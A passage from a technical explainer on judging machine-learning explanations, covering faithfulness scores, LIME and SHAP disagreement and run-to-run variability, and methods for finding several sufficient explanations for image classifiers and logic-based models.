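- The ablation score disturbs features one after another in the order of the explanation's ranking and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls.
- The bottleneck distance compares the overall geometric shape of each set of explanations with the others, and the set closest to the rest wins.

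The correlations between the three rankings showed little consensus. Barr and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They took the exact explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs, so that each version was less faithful than the one before. Only the ablation score fell steadily. The bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the explanations had been shuffled, and PGI did not consistently reflect the loss of faithfulness.

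The three scores do not deserve equal weight. The bottleneck distance measures similarity to other explanations, so if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably select a bad one, as the paper acknowledges. In the paper's list of the three best explanations for each dataset, the ablation score and PGI always rank the same three in the same order, so all the disagreement there comes from the bottleneck distance. The ablation and PGI rankings differ only lower down, which matters less to someone who wants the best explanation.

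Another weakness of PGI is that its settings affect which explanation scores best. On a dataset of spam emails, Barr and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients under several backgrounds. Examples from the opposite class gave the best score for $k$ up to 11, a sample of the training data for $k$ from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger $k$. With one type of random change, random numbers scored better than the explanation based on medians. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a similar problem for insertion and deletion, two popular scores that add or remove features in order of importance. The ranking of methods under these scores depends heavily on what replaces the missing features.

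Later studies make it clearer which scores to avoid. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by a known amount and checked which scores detected the damage. Infidelity failed this test. It uses the attributions to predict how the output will respond to changes in the input, then averages the squared error. An explanation with its values shuffled could score better than the intact one. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to models that read scanned documents. Infidelity gave nearly identical results for almost all the methods and did not correlate with any other faithfulness score. The same was true of monotonicity, which was nearly always 0. But five other faithfulness scores correlated strongly with one another, so the disagreement that Barr and colleagues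 found is not universal.

Even reliable scores for explanations can conflict, because they can test different properties. Sufficiency, a common score, is the drop in the model's output when only the selected features remain, and a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness, also common, is the drop when only the selected features are removed, and a larger drop is better. Suppose an alarm's output is 0.6 if at least one of two smoke detectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, reads 1, plus 0.4 if a heat sensor, $x_3$, reads 1. All three read 1, so the output is 1. If removing a feature sets it to 0, either smoke detector is the best single feature by sufficiency, with a drop of 0.4 compared with 0.6 for the heat sensor. The heat sensor is best by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the output by 0.4, while removing one smoke detector changes nothing.

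| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The smoke detector scores higher on sufficiency and the heat sensor scores higher on comprehensiveness, and both scores are correct. The smoke detector contributes more on its own, but the other detector can replace it, while nothing can replace the heat sensor.

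Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each reverse the ranking given by another. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies which inputs to compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The setting can justify some of these choices. For example, US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting supported some of its choices and left others open.

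A faithfulness score is therefore useful for choosing an explanation only if it tests the property the written question is about, and if it reliably falls when someone damages a good explanation. Even then, the best-scoring methods may disagree. In the document study, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and a method based on the model's attention weights did best across all the criteria. Saifullah and colleagues used these three to find out what a model called LayoutLMv3 relies on when it classifies scanned pages. On one dataset, up to 80% of the top features in the attention-based explanations came from the page image. Occlusion also ranked the image highly, but Integrated Gradients gave most weight to the text, so it remained unclear whether the model relies mainly on the text or the image, despite the methods' good scores.

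### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements of LIME and SHAP resemble the original ones. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared the two methods on a credit-risk model with 17 input columns. The methods shared eight of their top ten features, a feature agreement of 0.8, where random lists would average 0.59. They agreed less on the order. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.43, too weak a result to rule out chance (p = 0.18). That tau corresponds to a pairwise rank agreement of about 0.71. This may be acceptable for a lender that lists reasons without ranking them, but it isn't for one that names a single main reason.

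Scores for explanations written in ordinary language also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to explanations of answers to commonsense questions. On average across four language models, the explanation passed one test and failed the other in 48% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

Other recent studies measure disagreement between models rather than between explanation methods. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) calculated SHAP values for language models that classify financial data and for LightGBM, a standard model based on decision trees. The values agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50–60% of the time. Because the explanation method was the same, the disagreement suggests that the models use the data differently.

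White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, compared six types of classifier on five datasets of genes, music, images and emails. Each classifier could give one item several labels, such as several moods for a piece of music. On average, two classifiers disagreed on only 0.4% to 10.7% of decisions, depending on the dataset, but they often relied on different features. For one label in a collection of Enron emails, the 20 most important features for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbour classifier had none in common, in ten repeated runs. That is about the overlap expected by chance, since two random lists of 20 from the 1,001 features would share 0.4 features on average.

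For another Enron label, the logistic regression, the random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier all ranked the same word first. White proposes a way to distinguish labels like this from those with no overlap, without looking inside the models. The FLEX tool fits one linear approximation to a classifier's predictions and gives every feature a weight for each label. White then divides a label's largest weight by its average weight to get its concentration, which was 10.4 for the label with the shared top word and 5.7 for the label with no overlap. Across labels, higher concentration went with less disagreement in all five datasets, but the link was statistically significant in only two (correlations of −0.57 and −0.55). The other three datasets had between 6 and 12 usable labels each, too few to detect a moderate effect.

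There are two reasons to be careful with White's result. First, the study compared each classifier's own internal measure of importance, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression and the feature importances of a random forest, so the explanation method changed with the model and may account for some of the disagreement. Second, the classifiers' agreement on predictions is less impressive for rare labels, because most decisions are an easy "no". In the music dataset, the explanations disagreed most for the mood "happy-pleased", a label that one classifier gave to 26 pieces and another to 58. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) addresses the second problem by controlling for how far the models' predictions agree.

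White's study also shows a weakness in the top-$k$ measures. If two features are near-copies, one classifier may use the first and another the second, and feature agreement counts this as a complete mismatch. For the gene and image datasets, White therefore grouped features with a correlation above 0.7 and checked whether the classifiers chose the same group. The same correction makes sense when comparing explanation methods on one model, provided the reader would also consider the grouped features interchangeable.

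None of these results suggests that newer methods agree more. Most recent studies still compare LIME, SHAP and gradient methods, which date from 2017 or earlier, and the attention-based method in the document study gave another conflicting explanation. *GRANITE* (2026) instead searches for regions of the input space where different feature-based explanations agree. Within such a region, the choice between the compared methods matters little, but the explanation they share may still be unfaithful to the model.

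## Separating random variation from real disagreement

When LIME and SHAP rank an applicant's features differently, the difference means little until the analyst knows how much each method's rankings vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether grouping a numerical feature, such as age, into bands changes the explanations. For LIME, the rankings before and after banding had a median correlation of at least 0.986, while two runs on the unchanged data with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.944. Banding therefore changed the rankings less than rerunning LIME with a new seed did. This doesn't show that banding makes LIME more stable, because the runs with and without banding shared a seed. An analyst who ran each version once, with different seeds, could easily have attributed a random change to the banding.

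### Why SHAP gives different answers when repeated

An exact Shapley value requires the model's average output for every subset of the features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Eight features have 256 subsets, 16 have 65,536, and 30 have more than a billion. For each subset, the software runs the model once per background row, filling in the absent features from that row. With 16 features and 790 background rows, one exact explanation takes almost 52 million model runs.

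SHAP's general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, therefore evaluates only a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. According to the SHAP documentation, the default is $2d+2048$ subsets for $d$ features, or 2,080 for 16 features. Analysts usually also replace the full background data with a small sample of rows, often 100. Both shortcuts add random error. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled subsets, so halving the typical error takes four times as many subsets. The same rule applies to randomly drawn background rows.

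The credit score of 2 × income + savings shows how the choice of background rows alone can change an explanation. For the applicant with income 5 and savings 8, income contributes 6 and savings contributes 4 when their background means are 2 and 4. Suppose that income has a standard deviation of 2 in the background population, savings has one of 4, and the two are unrelated. With 10 random rows, savings would get a larger contribution than income in about 13% of runs. With 100 rows, this would happen about once in 5,000 runs. More rows are needed when the contributions are closer. If the applicant had savings of 9.5, the contributions would be 6 and 5.5, and the order would be wrong in about 19% of runs even with 100 rows.

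### The two-seed protocol

Hwang and colleagues designed a protocol to compare this kind of error with the effect of retraining the model. To measure how far an explanation depends on which model the training happened to produce, they train the model with five model seeds, which control the randomness in training, and keep the explainer's settings fixed. To measure run-to-run variation, they explain a single trained model with five explainer seeds, which determine the background rows the software draws. Either way, the five explanations of the same case give ten pairs to compare.

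They compare each pair in three ways. One is the vector distance, which is the straight-line distance between the two lists of contributions. It can be small even when readers would notice a change. For example, if two features score 0.050 and 0.049 in one run and swap scores in another, the leading feature changes but the distance is only 0.0014.

The top-3 Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two top-three sets. For {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Replacing two features gives 0.8, and replacing all three gives 1.

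Rank-biased overlap also takes the order into account. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed it for tasks such as comparing the results of different search engines. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the two rankings have in common in their first $\ell$ places. Hwang and colleagues calculate

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{d},\qquad p=1-\frac1d$$

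Identical rankings score 1, and differences near the top lower the score the most. With four features, swapping the top two gives a score of 0.75, while swapping the bottom two gives 0.95.

A distance of 0.5 might be large or small for a random process, so the protocol also includes randomized baselines. For rankings, the baseline is the Mallows model, which starts from one central order and generates random variations on it. Each pair of features that ends up in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by $q$, which Hwang and colleagues vary from 0.3 to 0.5. For vectors, the baseline divides a fixed amount of importance $T$ at random among the features, giving on average a share $\rho$ to a leading group of $r$ features. The typical distance between two such random vectors is

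$$T\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{1+\kappa}},\qquad c=\rho^2/r+(1-\rho)^2/(d-r)$$

where $c$ is larger when a few features hold most of the importance, and a larger $\kappa$ means less random variation. The lowest baseline value over a range of settings becomes the threshold, and the protocol counts how many pairs exceed it.

### How often the explanations changed

Hwang and colleagues applied the protocol to four tabular datasets and five types of model, with 100 background rows. The vector distance almost never exceeded its threshold, but the top-three lists often exceeded theirs. The table shows this for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The last column compares the two seeds across model types.

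| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of explainer runs above the top-3 threshold | Seed that usually caused more disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | model |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | model |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | explainer |

The contrast between the two measures is smaller than it looks because their thresholds are not equally strict. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula above gives a vector threshold of about 0.125 with the study's settings ($T=0.4$, $r=3$, $\rho$ up to 0.8 and $\kappa$ up to 15). Explanations from random background rows were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation that used all the training data, so run-to-run variation would have had to be many times larger to exceed the threshold. The top-3 threshold was below 0.5, so replacing a single feature was enough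 to exceed it. The percentages in the table are therefore the share of pairs with different top-three sets. They are useful as such, but they don't show that the variation was greater than chance. Hwang and colleagues also chose $q$ partly because it matched the variation they had observed, and they describe the baselines as yardsticks rather than significance tests.

Many of these changes could be harmless swaps between third and fourth place. The leading feature differed in only 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit, it differed in 42.9% of pairs, and it changed across five runs for 67.7% of applicants. If a refusal letter named one main reason, that reason would often depend on the seed.

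Explanations of confident predictions were not always stable. Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, those with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. But on Give Me Some Credit, for several types of model, they varied as much or more for predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1. This may be because the contributions are small and close together, as in the example with 6 and 5.5. The prediction for Alice, the refused applicant whose two explanations shared no top-three feature, was also confident, with a 0.94 probability of bad credit risk.

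Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all the run-to-run variation to background rows, because the explainer seed did not fully control the random choice of subsets. Their other results help to separate the two sources. With ten features or fewer, KernelSHAP evaluated every subset, so only the rows could vary. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced the disagreement to about zero. On German Credit, where the software evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets, the top-three sets still differed in about 9–13% of pairs with all 790 training rows, so the remaining disagreement must come from sampling subsets.

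The table suggests that using more SHAP samples would reduce disagreement on the larger datasets but leave its main source unchanged on the smaller ones. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule about size. A deterministic explainer makes it easier to measure how much variation comes from the model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses SHAP on logistic regressions, where the same model always receives the same explanation, so any variation comes from the models. The amount of variation also depends on what else changes with the seed. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of 37% of feature pairs was unstable when each seed changed the split between training and test data, compared with 23% when 50 models shared the same split.

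### Stable explanations that miss the target

One remedy is a more representative background sample. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) selects rows by kernel thinning, which looks for a small subset whose distribution closely matches the full data. Kernel thinning often achieved the same accuracy as random sampling with a half to a third as many rows. Hwang and colleagues found a smaller benefit for rankings. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature changed in 32.0% of pairs with kernel thinning, compared with 42.9% with random rows, but on German Credit and Diabetes it changed slightly more often with kernel thinning.

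K-means clustering makes the results of repeated runs far more similar, and the SHAP documentation suggests it for larger problems. It replaces the data with cluster centres. SHAP then rounds each feature of a centre to the nearest value in the data, so the resulting row may not describe any real case. More importantly, the centres leave out the variation within each cluster, which matters unless the model is linear.

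Suppose a model outputs 1 if an applicant's debt is above 10 and 0 otherwise. Four background applicants have debts of 0, 0, 0 and 12, so the average output is 1/4. For a new applicant with a debt of 12, debt contributes 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. If K-means condenses the background into one centre, the mean debt of 3 becomes 0 after rounding, and debt contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Every run returns 1, even though the correct contribution relative to the four applicants is 3/4.

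The same thing happened on a real dataset, Give Me Some Credit, where K-means explanations were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data explanation as those from random rows. For a decision tree, the top-three set differed from the full-data set in 89% of comparisons with K-means, 16% with kernel thinning and 6% with random rows. The decision tree is the cleanest test because, for some neural networks, the compared runs did not reproduce quite the same model output.

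An analyst can legitimately choose the cluster centres as the comparison group, since the choice of background is part of the question. But if the question is about all applicants, agreement between K-means runs is not evidence that the explanations are accurate. Random rows are better for that question because their errors average out. If the software evaluates every subset of features, averaging five explanations, each based on a different 100 rows, gives exactly the explanation for the pooled 500 rows.

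### Error estimates from a single run

Rerunning an explainer takes a lot of computing time. One set of explanations for the 9,000 test cases in the Give Me Some Credit dataset took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Some methods avoid reruns by estimating the error during a single run.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents two early examples, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They fit the same linear models as LIME and KernelSHAP but use Bayesian regression, which gives each feature a range of plausible weights as well as a best estimate. In one explanation of a COMPAS prediction, the ranges overlapped after 100 altered copies of the input, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 copies, one feature was clearly ahead.

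Slack and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from 100 copies and checked whether the intervals contained the estimate from 10,000. Depending on the dataset, 91–97% did for BayesLIME and 88–98% for BayesSHAP. The method also predicts how many more copies are needed to reach a given interval width. For images of the handwritten digit 4, that number ranged from 200 to 20,000, which is a good reason not to use one fixed number for every input.

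Covert and Lee proposed running KernelSHAP until the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest contributions. They also found that pairing each sampled subset with its complement reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about nine on average. Current software has adopted these ideas. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values for up to eight features by default. Otherwise, it samples until the errors are small and reports those errors. *shapr* (2025) describes a similar procedure for conditional Shapley values.

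These error estimates measure the error from sampling subsets or altered copies, but they take the background rows as given. On Give Me Some Credit, KernelSHAP evaluated every subset, so this kind of error was zero, yet the leading feature changed in 42.9% of pairs. Anyone who samples the background can see that variation only by redrawing the rows. An explanation can also have a narrow interval and still be unsuitable. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that BayesLIME can describe a strongly curved model badly because it fits a straight line.

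Rankings need a test of their own, since two features can each have a narrow interval and still be too close to order. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests that limit the probability of reporting a wrong top feature or top-$K$ set. At an error rate of 5%, the test could not confirm the top feature for more than a quarter of the German Credit cases they examined. For two features with estimated contributions $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$, the approximate number of samples needed to settle their order is

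$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\phi_i-\phi_j}\right)^2\left(s_i^2+s_j^2\right)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples. If both are 0.2 and the gap is 0.02, this gives about 770 samples. With a gap of 0.01, it gives about 3,100. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many errors, so Goldwasser and Hooker either use a stricter test or discard the old samples for the two features before trying again.

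### How many runs, and when to buy more samples

No source gives a universal number of runs, but the results above support a working rule.

1. **Remove the randomness that is cheap to remove.** With about ten features or fewer, evaluate every subset. If the dataset is small, use all of it as background.
2. **Otherwise, start with five runs.** Keep the model fixed, and draw new background rows and new subsets each time. Compare whatever the reader will see, such as the three reasons in a letter. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability scores for LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although five runs gave a somewhat distorted result on one dataset.
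3. **Use more runs if a rare change would matter.** If a different top feature appears in 20% of runs, five runs will miss it about a third of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 10% of runs.
4. **Buy more samples if the result changes and the change affects a decision.** Add subsets if the result varies with the background rows fixed, and add rows if it varies only when the rows change.
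5. **Report the distribution if the order remains unsettled.** This applies when the budget runs out, or when the features are so close that their order has no practical importance.

Using more background rows reduces random variation, with diminishing returns. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explained a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care, using 100 different backgrounds of each size. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature, but took about ten times as much computation. The exact ranking of features across all patients still changed between draws, particularly in the middle. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, going from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%.

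Alice's case shows when to stop. Hwang and colleagues give this summary of five runs:

| Feature | Median contribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
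| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

They call a feature part of the stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Alice has no such feature, while the median applicant in the dataset has three. The contributions of her savings and checking account differ by 0.005, or half a percentage point of predicted risk. If we treat each run as one sample and estimate the standard deviations roughly from the ranges in the table, then by the formula above we would need about 80 more runs to settle which is larger, so it would be more sensible to call them tied. But existing credit lines contributed 0.004 in one run and 0.084 in another, and that difference could change the advice Alice receives, so it justifies more samples.

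The distribution describes uncertainty about one set of numbers, because the model, the applicant and the background population stay the same. It should not be presented as five equally good explanations of the refusal.

The same runs show whether two methods really disagree. Five runs of LIME and five of SHAP give ten pairs within each method and 25 mixed pairs, with one run from each. Suppose that the three top-ranked features differ in 30% of the SHAP pairs, 40% of the LIME pairs and 45% of the mixed pairs. Random variation could then account for most of the apparent disagreement between the methods. If the features instead differ in 95% of the mixed pairs, random variation could not account for most of it, and the analyst should look for a cause in what the two methods measure. Analysts can compare two trained models in the same way, by running the explainer several times on each.

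## Finding several sufficient or counterfactual explanations within one model

Even without random variation, one prediction can have several correct explanations, as in the alarm example, where either of two smoke detectors is enough to set off the alarm. For images, researchers search for these alternatives. For smaller models, they can use logic to produce a list that is guaranteed to be complete.

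### Searching a photograph for regions that are enough

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for small regions of a photograph that an image classifier recognises on their own. A region counts if the classifier keeps at least 90% of its original confidence in the class when the rest of the photograph is blacked out. The region must also be minimal, meaning that removing any more of it would drop the confidence below that threshold.

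This is a weaker standard than the sufficient explanations defined earlier, which guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Here, a region of a photograph only has to be sufficient when everything else is black. When the researchers blurred the rest of the photograph instead, small regions were sufficient in more images, perhaps because black areas create artificial edges that mislead the classifier.

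There are far too many combinations of pixels to test, so the method works on a coarse grid:

1. Cut the photograph into 7 × 7 = 49 patches. Even these have about 560 trillion possible combinations.
2. Rank the patches with a heatmap, an attribution method that scores each part of an image. Start with the $w$ highest-ranked patches, each as a separate region. The widest search used $w=15$.
3. Extend each region by one patch in 15 different ways, using the 15 highest-ranked patches that it does not yet contain. With $w=15$, this gives 225 candidates.
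4. Run the classifier on all the candidates and keep the $w$ regions with the highest confidence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the regions reach the 90% threshold, and keep the minimal ones.

This procedure is a beam search, which develops several partial solutions at once. Shitole and colleagues applied it to VGG, an image classifier, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region no larger than ten patches, or a fifth of the image. Two standard heatmap methods found a region that small for only about half of the images.

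The widest search found an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image for the VGG classifier and 1.73 for ResNet-50. When two regions could share one patch, the averages were 4.51 and 3.41. The 1.87 average is inconsistent with the paper's breakdown for VGG, in which 79% of the images had one non-overlapping region, 15% had two, and 3% had three or four. Those shares imply an average of about 1.2. The remaining 3% of images would need more than 20 regions each to raise it to 1.87, which the reported variance of about 1 rules out.

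The lower figure is more credible. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, ran the same search on VGG19 and found only one region for 83% of 3,923 images. By this standard, most photographs have one explanation and a sizeable minority have several that don't overlap. The search can miss regions, however. Widening it from $w=3$ to $w=15$ reduced the share of images with only one region from 84% to 79%.

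Many of the regions are near-duplicates, so Shitole and colleagues select three that overlap as little as possible and use them as the starting points of a structured attention graph. Below each region, the graph shows the smaller regions that result from deleting one patch, with the classifier's confidence for each. The deletions continue until the confidence drops below 40%. The graph therefore shows how much confidence each patch adds to a particular set of other patches.

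In one case, VGG classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart. A fence in the photograph gave the wrong class a confidence of 52%, and adding the fence's reflection raised it to more than 83%. The reflection was not enough without the fence. A heatmap has only one number for the reflection, so it cannot show this dependence. People who used the graphs were better than heatmap users at predicting how the classifier would respond to partly hidden photographs.

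### How the standard changes the number of explanations

Chockler and colleagues developed an alternative called MULTEX, which is now part of a software tool called ReX. It accepts a region if the classifier gives that region the same top class as the whole photograph, whatever the confidence. It does not use a fixed grid, so the regions can have any shape. The search has four stages:

1. Estimate each pixel's responsibility for the class. In theory, a pixel's responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest group of pixels that includes it and jointly causes the output. Each detector in the alarm example has a responsibility of 1/2, because silencing the alarm means changing both. For photographs, the software approximates these values by masking large random pieces, dividing the important ones further, and combining the results of many rounds.
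2. Place a circular "searchlight" at random and mask everything outside it. If the classifier does not return the right class, enlarge the circle. If several enlargements fail, move it towards pixels with higher responsibility.
3. Once the class is right, trim the region by starting again from a blank image and adding pixels from the circle, most responsible first, until the class returns.
4. After several searches, keep as many regions as possible without exceeding a chosen limit on overlap.

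ReX runs ten searches by default, according to the *Multiple Explanations* page of its documentation. In the page's example, five searches found four separate regions, each enough on its own for the model to predict the class "peacock".

The latest version of the MULTEX study compares MULTEX with Shitole and colleagues' grid search on three classifiers. The shares below come from the study's counts for 3,923 ImageNet photographs.

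| Classifier | Images with several regions: grid search, 90% of confidence | MULTEX, 90% of confidence | MULTEX, same top class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt | 28% | 13% | 98% |
| ViT | 10% | 5% | 31% |

Chockler and colleagues conclude that MULTEX generally finds more explanations. With the 90% requirement, that is true for ResNet50, but for the other two classifiers the grid search found several regions more often. MULTEX's regions were smaller, covering about 8% of the image on average, compared with 14% for the grid search.

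The grid search also has a flaw that affects the comparison. It checks only the confidence in the original class, so it can accept a region for which another class scores higher. If a classifier is 30% confident that a photograph shows a dog, a region that scores 27% for "dog" passes even if it scores 40% for "cat". With ResNet50, about 6% of the grid search's explanations had a top class other than the original. This rose to 98% when Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold to almost zero.

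The choice of standard affected the results more than the choice of method. For ConvNeXt, the same software found several explanations for 13% of the images under the 90% standard and 98% under the top-class standard. Small parts of an image were usually enough for ConvNeXt to pick the right class, but not to make it as confident as it was about the whole image. A count of explanations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used. The top-class standard is suited to explaining why the model chose a class, and the 90% standard to explaining why it was so confident.

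Additional explanations can also reveal errors that are not visible in the first one. ResNet50 correctly classified a photograph of a tennis player as "racket". MULTEX found two regions that included part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third region showed only part of the player's shorts, but the classifier still labeled it "racket", with a confidence of 0.25. An accuracy test would count this photograph as a success, and an analyst who saw only the first region would probably agree. One photograph cannot establish that the classifier generally confuses tennis clothes with rackets, but running it on photographs of players without rackets would test this.

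### Listing every sufficient explanation

Exact methods translate the model into logical formulas. A program called a solver can then check whether any input that shares certain feature values receives a different class. If no such input exists, those values guarantee the prediction.

To find one sufficient explanation, the software starts with all the features fixed and releases them one at a time. If the remaining fixed features still guarantee the prediction, the released feature stays free. Otherwise, the software fixes it again. In the alarm example, releasing $x_1$ first produces the explanation "$x_2$ is 1", and releasing $x_2$ first produces "$x_1$ is 1". The order of release, often the order of the columns in a table, determines which explanation the user receives.

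To find all of them, the software relies on the fact that every minimal change (a contrastive explanation) overlaps every sufficient explanation. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, describe a loop that builds both lists together. Applied to the OR alarm, it runs as follows:

| Step | Features to fix | Do they guarantee the alarm? | What the solver learns |
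|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no, since (0, 0) silences it | changing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ is a minimal change |
| 2 | $x_1$ | yes | "$x_1$ is 1" is a sufficient explanation |
| 3 | $x_2$ | yes | "$x_2$ is 1" is a sufficient explanation |
| 4 | no candidates left | – | both lists are complete |

Each candidate must overlap every minimal change found so far, contain no unnecessary features, and not contain a sufficient explanation already on the list. If a candidate is not sufficient, some change to the features outside it alters the output. The solver reduces that change to a minimal one, which later candidates must overlap. After step 3, any set that overlaps $\{x_1,x_2\}$ already contains a known explanation, so the loop can stop.

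Listing every explanation for a case is practical for some models that people use. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* reports complete lists for models made of many small decision trees. The average number of sufficient explanations per case ranged from 1.8 on a lending dataset to 59.2 on German Credit. The German Credit cases took 17 seconds each on average and 193 seconds at most.

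### When the list is too long

The number of explanations can grow exponentially. Suppose a stricter alarm covers three rooms with two detectors each, and it sounds exactly when at least one detector in every room reads 1. All six detectors currently read 1. Changing both detectors in any one room silences the alarm, so there are three minimal changes. A sufficient explanation needs one detector from each room, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. With 20 rooms, there are 20 minimal changes but more than a million sufficient explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that $m$ minimal changes, each with two features and none in common, produce $2^m$ sufficient explanations. Conversely, a short list of sufficient explanations can have a very long list of minimal changes.

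The largest possible number for $n$ features is

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

because no minimal explanation can contain another. Chockler and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit: an all-green image and a classifier that only checks whether at least half of the pixels, rounded down, are green. Any half of the pixels is then a sufficient explanation. For 49 patches, the limit is about 63 trillion.

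Models trained on ordinary data can also have very many sufficient explanations for one decision. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found 482,185,073,664 sufficient explanations for a single decision tree's classification of one handwritten digit, and some of them differed in many pixels. Decision trees are often considered interpretable because a reader can follow the path from the first question to the answer. Here, that path is only one explanation among billions, and it may include unnecessary features.

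Computing even one explanation can be hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to find the smallest explanation of each kind. For a single decision tree, the smallest change can be found quickly, but no known algorithm finds the smallest sufficient explanation quickly in every case. When several models vote, both problems are generally hard, even with just two linear models, though combinations of a few decision trees are an exception. These are worst-case results, which is why the German Credit lists were still feasible.

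For neural networks, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the minimal changes first and deriving the smallest sufficient explanation from them is often faster. Some methods give a narrower guarantee. The explanations in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), for example, hold only for inputs within a chosen distance of the original. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the loop to concepts instead of pixels. It assumes that a sufficient explanation stays sufficient when concepts are added, so it can replace each logical check with a single run of the model. If that assumption is false, the list of explanations loses its guarantee.

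A long list of explanations can still have a simple structure. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives the example of Susan, a patient who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A decision tree returns "yes" for her, and this decision has two sufficient explanations, age with blood type and age with weight. Age appears in both, so changing it alone could change the decision. Either blood type or weight is sufficient when combined with age, so changing the decision without changing her age would require changing both.

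Audemard and colleagues call a feature necessary if it appears in every sufficient explanation, relevant if it appears in at least one, and irrelevant if it appears in none. For a decision tree, all the features can be sorted into these groups quickly, even when there are too many explanations to list. For any model, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction, so an exact method can find the necessary features by checking one at a time.

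Single-feature changes revealed a flaw in a classifier that distinguishes real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* lists every pixel that could by itself change the classification of a real 6, and many are at the edge of the image. The program that generated the fake digits sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to detect this defect. SHAP also marked the edge pixels as important, but its heatmap did not make clear why.

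### Counterfactuals that offer different options

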